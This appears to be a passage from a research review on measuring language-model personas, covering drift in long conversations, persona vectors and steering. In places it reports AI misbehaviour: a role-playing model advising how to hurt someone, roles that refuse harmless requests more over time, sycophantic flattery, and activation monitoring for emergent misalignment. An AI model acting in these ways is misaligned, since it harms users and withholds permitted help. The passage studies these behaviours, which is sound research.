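With ten versions of each and s = 0.2, the standard error of the difference is 0.09, and the difference is far too large for the wording to explain. With s = 0.9, the standard error is 0.40, and another ten versions could plausibly show no difference. The versions must differ because an effect that appears every time under one item order may still be caused by that order, as Yuan's results show.

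The shift should also follow a feature of the situation that the tester named in advance. If the assistant is supposed to become firmer when the other side is hostile, the tester can keep the refund dispute and change only the seller's manner. Firmness should rise with a hostile seller and fall with a courteous one. A friendly conversation about a refund that went smoothly is a good control, because if the assistant becomes firm there too, it is probably reacting to the word "refund". Mischel and Shoda found the same kind of if-then pattern in children, but with a model the tester can change one feature and keep everything else the same.

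*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) offers some evidence of such regularity inside models. The researchers gave a model 1,200 questions on each of four topics and found that questions on the same topic produced similar activations in neurons they had linked to personas. However, their method looks for the directions that best separate the labelled topics, which makes clusters more likely to appear, and questions on the same topic also share vocabulary. It would be more convincing to predict the activations for new situations that share the relevant feature but not the vocabulary.

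A shift that passes both checks is very likely a state and not an error, but it may still be a bad response. Calling it adaptation implies that it suits the task, and judging that requires a standard outside the model, such as the result of a negotiation or the opinion of the person the assistant was helping. An agent that gives up 40 per cent of a refund avoids conflict, but the buyer it represents may have wanted the money. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the changes in their agents are useful as human adjustments are.

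Sometimes the suitable response is to hide a trait. In *MafiaPersona*, seven agents with assigned personas played Mafia, a game of hidden roles in which speech that reveals the persona makes a player less likely to survive. A highly neurotic persona still raised nervousness by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations in models from five developers, whereas a skilled human player would presumably try to look calm. The effect is consistent across models and has a clear cause, but it hurts the player, so the models adapted too little to the game. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they described the persona's behaviour as well as its traits, and the models may have treated visible nervousness as part of the role.

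Too much adaptation can be just as reliable. An assistant might flatter people whenever they share their own poems, whatever the wording or the kind of poem, and so pass the first two checks easily. The flattery would then be a stable part of its character, but a poet who wanted to improve would be better off without it.

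## How the persona changes over long conversations

In a long conversation, each reply becomes context for the next, so the model partly creates the situation it responds to. Persona drift is a change in the distribution of states as the conversation gets longer. Let P_t(s | M) be the distribution of a state s for unit M across many conversations after t rounds, where a round is one message and one reply. The persona has drifted if P_t differs from the distribution in a matched reference context.

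Suppose an assistant's warmth averages 4.0 at the start of its conversations. That mean may fall steadily, by 0.1 every ten rounds. The spread between conversations may widen, with some ending at 3 and others at 5 while the mean stays at 4.0. Or the mean may drop to 3.4 within a few rounds and stay there for the next hundred. A developer needs to know which of these is happening, because starting a new chat every fifty rounds would limit a steady decline but do little about an early drop.

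Averaging across conversations can hide how the persona changes. If every conversation's score drops suddenly from 4.0 to 3.4, but each at a different moment, the mean falls gradually even though no individual score does. A tester therefore has to follow individual conversations and draw several replies from each one at every point. With only one reply each, the tester couldn't tell whether replies within each conversation vary more late in the conversation or the conversations are becoming more different from one another.

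In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an early case of drift. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French". In each of eight rounds, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 random pairs of instructions, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

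### Copying a conversation to test it

Asking an assistant about its persona changes the conversation being measured, because the question and answer stay in the context. Ding and colleagues avoid this by copying a coding session up to a chosen step and asking the question only in the copy. They then discard the copy, and the original session continues without the question in its context.

They do the same with a second context, made of meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and turns. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees only the question and the reply, and scores the reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap for model M at step t is

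Δ(t, M) = (1/|P|) × Σ_p [J_filler(t, p) − J_real(t, p)]

P is the set of questions and J is the average score for question p in each context. A positive gap means the real session made the replies less like the trained assistant's. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83. The main results use five of the 25 questions, all about coding, including the one about a favourite programming language.

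Both contexts are equally long, so the gap excludes any change caused by length alone, and that change can be large. In a separate comparison, the gap was 0.20 against filler but 0.68 against an empty chat, so filler by itself lowered the score by nearly half a point. A user who compares a new chat with an old one sees both effects together.

### The default assistant after hours of coding

Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from 29 donors and tested 23 models from ten organisations on one of them, which contained 9,643 messages, counting both sides. Seventeen models lost at least 0.30 points. The average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 across the 22 models tested at all 12 chosen points. The remaining model, Kimi K2.6, was tested at only one point, where its gap was 1.00.

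In six of the models that drifted, the average gap was only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.61 for the coding questions and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. They still identified themselves as AI assistants but were more likely to claim tastes and experiences.

A small gap does not always mean that a model stayed cautious. Llama 3.3 70B did, scoring about 2.6 in both contexts, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 in both, which means it was already stating preferences after filler. Opus 4.1 did change in other ways. When the researchers asked for a single command and nothing else, its replies were typically 7 to 10 times as long after real sessions as after filler.

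Testing every model on the same session makes the models comparable, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on that session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant's turns, so nearly all the models were continuing another model's text. The figures therefore measure how readily a model adopts the manner of an existing transcript, which may differ from how much it drifts when it writes the assistant's turns itself.

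Claude Sonnet 5, tested on all 57 sessions, had a much smaller average gap of 0.165. Five judge models gave averages from −0.12 to +0.17, so even the sign of the gap depended on the judge. The main judge gave the highest average, and the combined estimate was 0.04. Qwen3-32B showed a clearer effect, with an average gap of 0.47 and a positive gap in every session, although a different judge scored it. On ten of the sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not always steadier.

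In a check on 190 replies, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 gave the same score 61 per cent of the time, so we would expect the judges to disagree as they do here. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores differed by more than one point in only about 6 per cent of cases, and both judges found the same average gap across the models tested. This is enough agreement to separate Haiku 4.5 from a model that barely changes, but not to establish a gap of 0.165.

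### Early onset and the case against slow accumulation

The gap often appeared within the first few dozen steps. The researchers asked four Claude models 25 questions in each context at early points in the same session. The table gives the gaps, with margins of error of up to about 0.5.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
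| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | +0.92 | +1.00 | +1.08 | +0.12 |

Most of Sonnet 4.5's gap was already present after one message, before anything could have accumulated. This looks much more like a jump to a different level than a steady decline, although the gaps of three models may have grown slightly more by step 1,000.

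Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly later on. If the assistant loosened up gradually while working with one person on one project, the gap should have grown through the session and depended on what happened in it. When Ding and colleagues replaced the real history with a shuffled version or with a session from unrelated work, the gap changed by less than 0.02 in both cases. The unrelated session contained none of the shared history, so the shift must come from something that real coding sessions have in common, perhaps the informal manner of the assistant's turns.

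Shuffling alone would not rule out the buildup of something whose order doesn't matter, such as casual remarks. The argument therefore also depends on the finding that the gap does not grow, which is less secure. Most measurements gave the model a fixed window of the session instead of the whole history, so a late checkpoint did not necessarily contain more text than an early one. With the full history, the change from beginning to end was +0.01, but the interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18, wide enough to include a change as large as Sonnet 5's average gap in either direction.

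Long sessions also go through compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier history to save space. If drift built up in the details of that history, compaction might reset it. Across 169 compactions, the gap of 0.165 fell by 0.03 on average, with an interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. This rules out a full reset, but compaction could still remove up to 45 per cent of the gap. A short corrective exchange, by contrast, restored the cautious manner in nearly all the models tested.

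### Assigned roles that fade

In the coding sessions, the assistant drifted away from its default persona. A model with an assigned role usually drifts towards that persona, so combining the two in a single rate of drift would be misleading.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of them the user interviewed the character, and in the rest the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

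The models got worse at keeping the character's style, showing knowledge of the character and avoiding remarks about being an AI, and they declined faster in the task conversations. Their Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a role. By the last round, an automated search found 41 per cent fewer word patterns that distinguished a model playing the character from the same model without a role. The longest conversations fitted well within the context windows, so the models still had access to the role description. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

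Some of these changes are good for safety. Early on, Gemma 3 27B in the role of a vampire gave advice on how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds it refused. But models in the interview conversations, which refused more harmless requests than the default assistant from the start, refused even more of them over time. The roles therefore did not fade evenly towards the default on every measure.

These results are averages over roles and models. The mean falls, but an average can't show whether the persona weakened gradually in each conversation or the model dropped out of character at some point.

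*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) also measured the spread. Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no assigned role. In 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, each model rated its own symptoms from 0 to 36 at three points, and three judge models rated what it had said. On a sample of 20 single-reply narratives, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

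| Assigned level | Self-rating, turn 6 to 18 | Judges' rating, turn 6 to 18 | Standard deviation of judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| Moderate | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Low | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| None | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

The models' self-ratings hardly changed as the behaviour faded, so a tester who relied on self-ratings would have missed the drift. A model can answer the questionnaire by consulting the role description, which is still in its context. Models without a role rated themselves near the middle of the scale, though the judges saw almost no symptoms in them.

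The judges read everything the model had said so far, so the later ratings also reflect the early turns. If they weighted all turns equally, the ratings for the high level (17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 at turns 6, 12 and 18) correspond to scores of 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three blocks of six turns. The decline would then be about 6 points instead of 3.5, and would slow over the conversation. But the topic may also have moved away from situations in which symptoms show, and the conversation partner had instructions to stay neutral and brief.

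The wider spread suggests that conversations diverged, but part of the widening must come from differences between models, because GPT 5.1 fell by 5.5 points at the high level and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 1.6. The judges also agreed less by turn 18, which could add noise to the ratings. A tester would need the standard deviation within each model to find out whether one model's conversations diverge.

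Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues cite variance shares as evidence of stability. In 3,473 separate conversations, the assigned level accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in both kinds of rating, and unexplained differences between repeated runs for about 7 per cent. Within the longer conversations, the turn accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the judges' ratings. Like an ICC, these shares depend heavily on how different the personas are, and the researchers chose very different ones. The fall of 3.5 points at the high level is still substantial, at 1.4 times the standard deviation at turn 6.

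### Models talking with each other

When two models converse, each model's replies become part of the other's context, and small tendencies can reinforce each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either between two copies of one model or between different models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style are close together.

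Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same region of the embedding space, whichever model was used, and then separated. Each model's final replies settled in their own region, some distance from every other model's. This also happened when Ko and Geiping removed the assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. They call these regions attractors, by analogy with the states into which a physical system settles. However, twenty turns is a short time to establish a stable state, and an embedding reflects more than the persona.

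Different models in one debate tended to become more alike. The distance between their final replies was 23.6 per cent smaller on average than the distance between the same models' replies when each debated a copy of itself. To see which model had moved, the researchers calculated

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints of A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and m_A is A's endpoint when it debates B. A pull of 0 means A did not move towards s_B, and 1 means it moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest average pull, at 0.67, and Claude Haiku had the smallest, at 0.27.

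Chance makes this measure too high. If A's reply to its own copy happened to land unusually far from B's region, a second reply would probably land closer even if B had no influence. The individual values are therefore less trustworthy than the overall shrinkage in distance, which does not have this bias. A judge model's ratings of the debates also suggest real influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the debate itself, and its partners did so more often when debating Haiku than when debating their own copies.

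When two models talk to each other, some of their drift may come from confusion about who said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed only how they presented the conversation history, labelling each line as the model's own or its partner's. In 150 conversations per format, the labels reduced drift in three models compared with the standard format, and human checkers found no remaining cases of one model echoing the other. Conversations between models may therefore overstate how much a model drifts with a human user.

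### Three explanations

Drift may occur because the model gives less weight to early instructions as the text after them grows. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Li and colleagues tracked part of this mechanism in a smaller LLaMA2 model over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed fairly level during a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. They point out that this is only a correlation between declining attention and declining adherence to the prompt. Forcing the model to attend more to the prompt did improve its adherence, but this doesn't show that lost attention caused the drift, because strengthening an instruction could help whatever had weakened it.

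Drift doesn't depend only on the amount of text, so distance from early instructions can't fully explain it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that roles faded faster in task conversations than in interviews, even after accounting for the number of tokens. Distance also can't explain the drift gap in coding sessions, because filler of equal length pushes any early instruction equally far back.

If the attention explanation is right, repeating the instruction should also undo the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with ADHD personas, in which judges rated only the latest four turns each time. Repeating the full role description reduced drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. These partial reductions are compatible with the attention explanation, because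 each repetition applied to a single reply. On the fixed schedule, only 3 of the model's 14 replies came directly after a repetition, so the description may have worked well in those replies. Instructions about the specific behaviours that had drifted cut drift by 87 per cent, but the model that wrote them had seen the ratings on the same items used to measure drift, so that figure is weak evidence about the cause.

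Another possibility is that the model takes its style from the recent text, as it would if it were continuing a novel. This predicts an early shift that depends on the kind of text and not on its history, as happened in the coding sessions. It also predicts that a model will shift in different directions with different partners, as it did in the debates, and that it may adopt its partner's instruction. Relabelling the history also had an effect, so it matters whose words the model takes the text to be.

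The characters in the interviews also faded, even though their conversation history was largely their own in-character replies, which should have kept them stable. Recent text therefore doesn't fully explain the change.

The interviews fit better with the view that training gives the model a strong default, and that a model playing a role gradually returns to that default. This would explain why fading characters came to resemble the same model without a role instead of becoming erratic. The ADHD ratings also moved toward those of models with no role, although after 18 turns the high level was still at 14.0, compared with 1.8 for models with no role.

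The default assistant also changes over long conversations, which a return to the default can't explain. The debates between copies suggest that a model may have a characteristic way of behaving in long conversations, different from how it behaves in a new chat. If so, testers studying how a role fades should compare it with the default assistant after an equally long conversation, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, rather than with the default assistant in a new chat.

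The two remaining explanations make opposite predictions for a model that plays a surly character and whose earlier replies have all been surly. The model should stay surly if recent text sets its style. If it instead returns to its default, it should become friendlier even when another writer supplied all the earlier replies in character. Existing studies let the model write its own earlier replies, so its first slip out of character becomes part of the recent text and could cause the next one.

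## Reading the persona's state from a model's activations

Most studies of drift score what a model writes, and a judge's rating from 0 to 3 is a coarse measure of a reply's character. With open models, researchers can also examine the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes. If some of these track the persona, researchers could use them to measure its state more finely, without a judge rating every reply.

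A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular combination of increases and decreases in the numbers. Some high-level characteristics of text correspond roughly to directions, so the stronger the characteristic, the further the activations lie along its direction.

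### From activations to one number per reply

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. To find one, researchers average the activations from replies that show a trait and subtract the average from replies that don't. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1 mini rated the replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other one less. They then averaged each reply's activations over all its tokens at one layer:

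v = average for altruistic replies − average for non-altruistic replies

A new reply with average activation a gets a score for how far it lies along v, called its projection:

projection = (a · v) / |v|

Sun and Zhang leave out the division by the length of v, which changes only the scale.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and altruistic replies averaged (4, 3) while the others averaged (1, −1). Then v is (3, 4), and the two averages have projections of 4.8 and −0.2. A new reply at (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, slightly below their midpoint. A reply at (−2, 4) also has a projection of 2.0, although its activations are quite different, because the projection ignores any difference perpendicular to v.

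A tester can treat each reply's projection, a single number, as a state and describe the distribution of many projections by its mean, spread and tails. Sun and Zhang projected 50 replies per condition in six economic games, such as one where the player decides how much of $100 to give away. Prompts that led the judge to rate replies as more altruistic also raised the replies' projections. This agreement is partly circular because the same judge had selected the replies used to define v.

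Replies to the selfish prompts had about the same ratings and projections as replies given without a prompt. Qwen may be selfish by default in these games. Alternatively, selfishness may lie in a different direction from altruism, in which case the projection would measure the low end of the distribution poorly.

### Finding the default assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that describes the persona as a whole rather than one trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. The questions were meant to bring out differences in character, for example by asking about people who take credit for others' work. A judge model checked whether each reply was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations from those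 that were.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role averages differ most. In all three models, the first component had bards, ghosts and similar characters at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very close to the reviewers' end. The distance was 3 per cent of the range between the most extreme roles. On the next nine components, the assistant was much less extreme, at 27 to 50 per cent of the range from the nearer end.

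The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average for all fully played roles. It points in a similar direction to the first component. That component depends on which roles the researchers chose, and 275 roles from a single profession would presumably have produced a different one. However, when Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component again separated assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

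In 18,777 replies from ordinary chats, the persona components explained 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Some of the variance along the persona components may also reflect content, because a pirate and a consultant differ in what they talk about as well as how they talk.

### Which conversations move the reading

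To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the projections stayed within the default assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. This happened in all three models studied, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

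The published curves average the activations across conversations at each turn, which hides the spread and the tail. Projecting each reply separately would show both.

The projections stayed steady in coding conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The difference may arise because their sessions were real, often much longer, and interrupted with personal questions. An assistant could handle every coding request in its default manner and still name a favourite language when someone asks.

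The latest message seems to matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues found that the user's message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the persona was before. However, someone in a therapy-like conversation tends to send one emotional message after another, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Sending the same message after a therapy-like conversation and after a coding one would separate the message's influence from that of the persona's earlier position.

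Lu and colleagues also tested whether the projection predicts harmful behaviour. They assigned Qwen and the other models various roles, asked an unrelated first question, and then made a harmful request. The projection of the first reply correlated at .39 to .52 with the rate of harmful second replies, or 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Harmful replies were very rare when the first reply was near the assistant end. Further away, the rate also depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A low projection is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which character the model has taken on.

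Behaviour may also stay changed after the projection returns to normal. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end after part of a coding session. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points instead of rising. The correlation between the projection and the score was −.80, but if it was calculated from only the four steering strengths, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, a third of the time. The result is better evidence that the cautious manner failed to return than that steering made it worse. The experiment used only one model and steered it at a single layer.

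### A steadier score for the neutral prompt

A persona vector can also be used to estimate a model's usual level of a Big Five trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* introduced a method for this called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). The model answers questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. A judge rates the first two sets of replies from 0 to 100, and the activations show where the neutral replies lie between them:

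c = (n · v) / (v · v)

score = s_neg + c × (s_pos − s_neg)

Here v is the persona vector, n is the average neutral activation minus the average under the discouraging prompt, and s_pos and s_neg are the judge's average ratings. The method limits c to between 0 and 1. In the two-coordinate example, if the neutral replies average (2, 1), then n is (1, 2) and c is 11/25, or 0.44. If s_pos is 90 and s_neg is 20, the score is 20 + 0.44 × 70, or about 51.

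The researchers repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts. The table gives the means and standard deviations for Llama 3 8B.

| Trait | Fifty-item questionnaire | Judged open-ended replies | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | 77.5 ± 5.1 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
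| Neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

PVNI varied least on every trait. This is impressive because PVNI was tested with different questions about the same trait, while the questionnaire's items were only reworded. But the scores also differ between methods. For neuroticism, PVNI is 20 points above the judge's rating, a gap many times larger than either standard deviation, and we can't tell from PVNI's greater stability which score is right. The researchers acknowledge that neutral replies may not lie on the line between the two extremes, which would make the interpolation inaccurate.

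Several features of PVNI would make its score steadier even if the persona varied. It averages activations over many replies. It also takes its two ratings under strong instructions, which may push the ratings towards the ends of the scale, where they have little room to vary. The limits on c also hide any movement beyond the two extremes.

To tell the two cases apart, a tester should compare the score's response to a real change with its response to rewording:

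sensitivity = change in score when the persona changes / standard deviation across rewordings

Suppose a new system prompt makes an assistant visibly more outgoing. A questionnaire score that rises by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10, has a sensitivity of 2 (the rise divided by the standard deviation). An activation score that rises by half a point, with a standard deviation of 1, has a sensitivity of 0.5, so it is the worse instrument even though its standard deviation is one-tenth as large. The PVNI experiments varied only the prompts used for measurement, so they estimate only the standard deviation.

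Projections can respond to real changes, as they did to altruistic prompts and therapy-like conversations, and PVNI may well do so too. But even a sensitive PVNI score would describe only the average under a neutral prompt, not the spread across contexts.

### What a direction may pick up

A persona vector inherits the assumptions of the prompts and the judge that define it. If the prompts for warmth produce replies full of exclamation marks, the vector will partly measure exclamation marks. Rewording the prompts can only partly check for this. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built directions for seven traits, such as honesty and sycophancy, and found the main direction in which further training moved four models. Paraphrasing the prompts or using fewer of them changed that direction little (cosine similarity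 of at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). However, paraphrases usually share the original prompts' idea of the trait, including any mistakes in it.

A single direction in a model's activations can also capture several traits. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that moving activations along one Big Five direction affected the intended trait most strongly but also shifted others. By contrast, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) used regression on the scores of 406 fictional characters and found nearly separate directions for the five traits in Llama 3.3 70B.

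The results may differ because subtracting averages captures everything that tends to change along with a trait, while regression finds whatever best predicts that trait's score and can ignore what it shares with other traits. The regression directions also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. But the characters' scores came from Llama's questionnaire answers in each role, so these directions may partly reflect how the model fills in questionnaires.

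Scores on several directions can distinguish models that look the same on one. Nghiem and colleagues found two Llama training runs with almost the same score on the main direction, although 4.0 per cent of replies were misaligned in one and 29.2 per cent in the other. The full set of seven scores distinguished them. A role may also add to the assistant instead of replacing it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) broke Gemma 3 4B's activations down into much narrower features and found that assigned roles kept many of the assistant's features while adding their own. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked these assistant features. On a single scale from assistant to role-play, a lower score could therefore mean either that assistant features have weakened or that role features have been added.

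A trait may also have more than one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that, to a first approximation, some changes to a steering vector have no effect on the model's output. Making such a change to a persona vector would change the projections onto it without changing its effect on behaviour. In their experiments, two methods of finding a direction often gave very different vectors with similar effects. In one case the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, so perhaps neither had much effect.

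A direction's meaning can also change during a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, the direction still worked for general science questions but was reversed for questions about consciousness. They studied factuality and ethics rather than personality, but a tester who uses a persona vector at turn 50 should check that it still separates high and low levels of the trait at that point.

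It is also unclear how much a projection reflects the model's state and how much it reflects the text. Lu and colleagues ran the replies of the post-trained Gemma 2 through its base version and found nearly identical persona components. They infer that these dimensions exist before post-training. But the base model had not written those replies, so its activations must partly reflect the character of the text it was given. Averaging activations over a finished reply may therefore be much like having a judge read the reply. Nghiem and colleagues instead measure activations at the last token before the reply, which seems better suited to predicting what the model will do.

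All these methods require access to a model's activations. Developers can read the activations of their own models, but outsiders can't read those of Claude or GPT. Lu and colleagues studied three open models, which they note were not frontier models. These models either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. An outsider could run a closed model's replies through an open model, but would then be measuring how the open model responds to the text.

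## Whether steering moves the distribution or only the moment

A developer who can read a persona's state from the activations can usually change the activations too, and prompts and further training can also change a persona. Any of these methods may make the next reply warmer, but a developer usually wants warmer replies in other conversations too, and can't tell from one reply whether that has happened.

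### What an intervention can change

An intervention can raise the mean level of a state in every context. It can also make replies more alike without changing the mean, or remove only the coldest replies. Some interventions work in only one kind of conversation. The effect may end when the intervention does, or it may last.

Suppose an assistant has five kinds of conversation equally often, and a developer tries two new system prompts. The table gives the average warmth of the replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

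| Context | Original prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Refund disputes | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Small talk | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Health questions | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Bereavement | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall mean | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Both prompts raise the overall mean by 0.2, so a tester who pooled all the replies would report the same small general shift for each. Prompt A does have a general effect, but prompt B adds a full point in conversations about bereavement and nothing anywhere else. To predict the effect for a particular group of users, the tester needs to know the effect in each context:

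change in the mean = Σ_c w(c) × d(c)

d(c) is the change in context c, and w(c) is that context's share of use. If half of a charity's conversations are about bereavement, prompt B raises the mean warmth across all its conversations by 0.5. The prompt would have almost no effect in a programming tool. Prompt B also brings the five context averages closer together, reducing their standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.36, while prompt A leaves it at 0.46.

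A tester can tell the two prompts apart with few replies. If warmth has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a context, and the tester collects ten replies with each prompt, the estimated effect in one context has a standard error of 0.22, so a one-point change would be easy to detect.

A full test compares replies without the intervention, with it and after its removal. It covers the contexts for which the developer designed the intervention as well as new ones, both early and late in a conversation. The tester should compare replies from the same point in the conversation, because the persona may drift anyway. The share of the effect that remains is then

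retained share = (mean after removal − mean without) / (mean with − mean without)

Suppose that warmth at turn 30 averages 3.0 in conversations that never had the instruction, 4.0 in those that still have it, and 3.2 in those that had it removed at turn 20. The retained share is 0.2.

Prompts and changes to activations leave the model's weights the same, so a new chat without the intervention must have the original distribution, unless a memory feature carries something over. Without such a feature, the effect can outlast removal only within the same conversation, through the text that the model wrote while the intervention was active. A tester should therefore keep that text when removing the intervention. Training leaves nothing to remove in this way, and the closest equivalent is to check whether its effect survives further training.

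### Separating level from variability

Psychologists who study treatments also have to distinguish a change in level from a change in variability. Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman (2016) extended latent state-trait theory to do this in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*. They reanalysed a trial in which 338 smokers used either nicotine or placebo patches while quitting. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how happy, calm and content they felt, and the analysis used ratings from three occasions before quitting and three afterwards.

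The model for a person's answer to item i on occasion t is

Y_it = T_i + δ_i × S_t + e_it

T_i is the person's trait level on that item, S_t is the state residual that all three items share, δ_i is how strongly the item reflects that residual, and e_it is error. Each person has one set of trait levels before quitting and another afterwards, and the variance of S_t can differ between the two phases. A treatment that raises people's usual mood raises the mean of T_i, while one that steadies their mood lowers the variance of S_t.

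Average trait levels rose by about 0.3 points in the nicotine patch group and did not change detectably in the placebo group. The variance of the state residual fell by 29 per cent in both groups, although the researchers had expected quitting to make moods more volatile. The patches therefore seem to have raised the average level without affecting variability. A comparison of means would have missed that moods in the placebo group became steadier.

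The evidence about the patches is stronger than the evidence about quitting, because the patches were randomly assigned but everyone in the study quit. People may also settle into routine answers after weeks of rating their mood, which would lower state variance. Geiser and colleagues checked this with smokers who were not quitting and found no significant fall in state variance over a similar period. That makes routine answers a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

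The results also show why a rise in consistency is hard to interpret. With error removed, the trait's share of the variance in calmness rose from .57 to .75. Steadier moods alone would have raised it to only about .65. The rest of the rise came from people becoming more different from one another in their usual calmness. If consistency rises after developers steer several assistants, the assistants may have become steadier or just less alike.

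A tester with many assistants could fit the same model, with the intervention off in one phase and on in the other. With a single assistant, the tester need only compare the variance between contexts in the two phases. Prompt B, for example, reduces that variance from 0.21 to 0.13. Sampling noise inflates both figures by s²/n, where s² is the variance of replies within a context and n is the number of replies averaged in each context, so the tester should subtract this amount before comparing them.

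### Reminders that last for one reply

Leins and colleagues' experiment with ADHD personas comes close to a removal test because each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. Judges rated the persona's symptoms from 0 to 54 in each block of four turns. On the fixed schedule, the third, fifth and seventh blocks each included a reply written with a reminder in the context.

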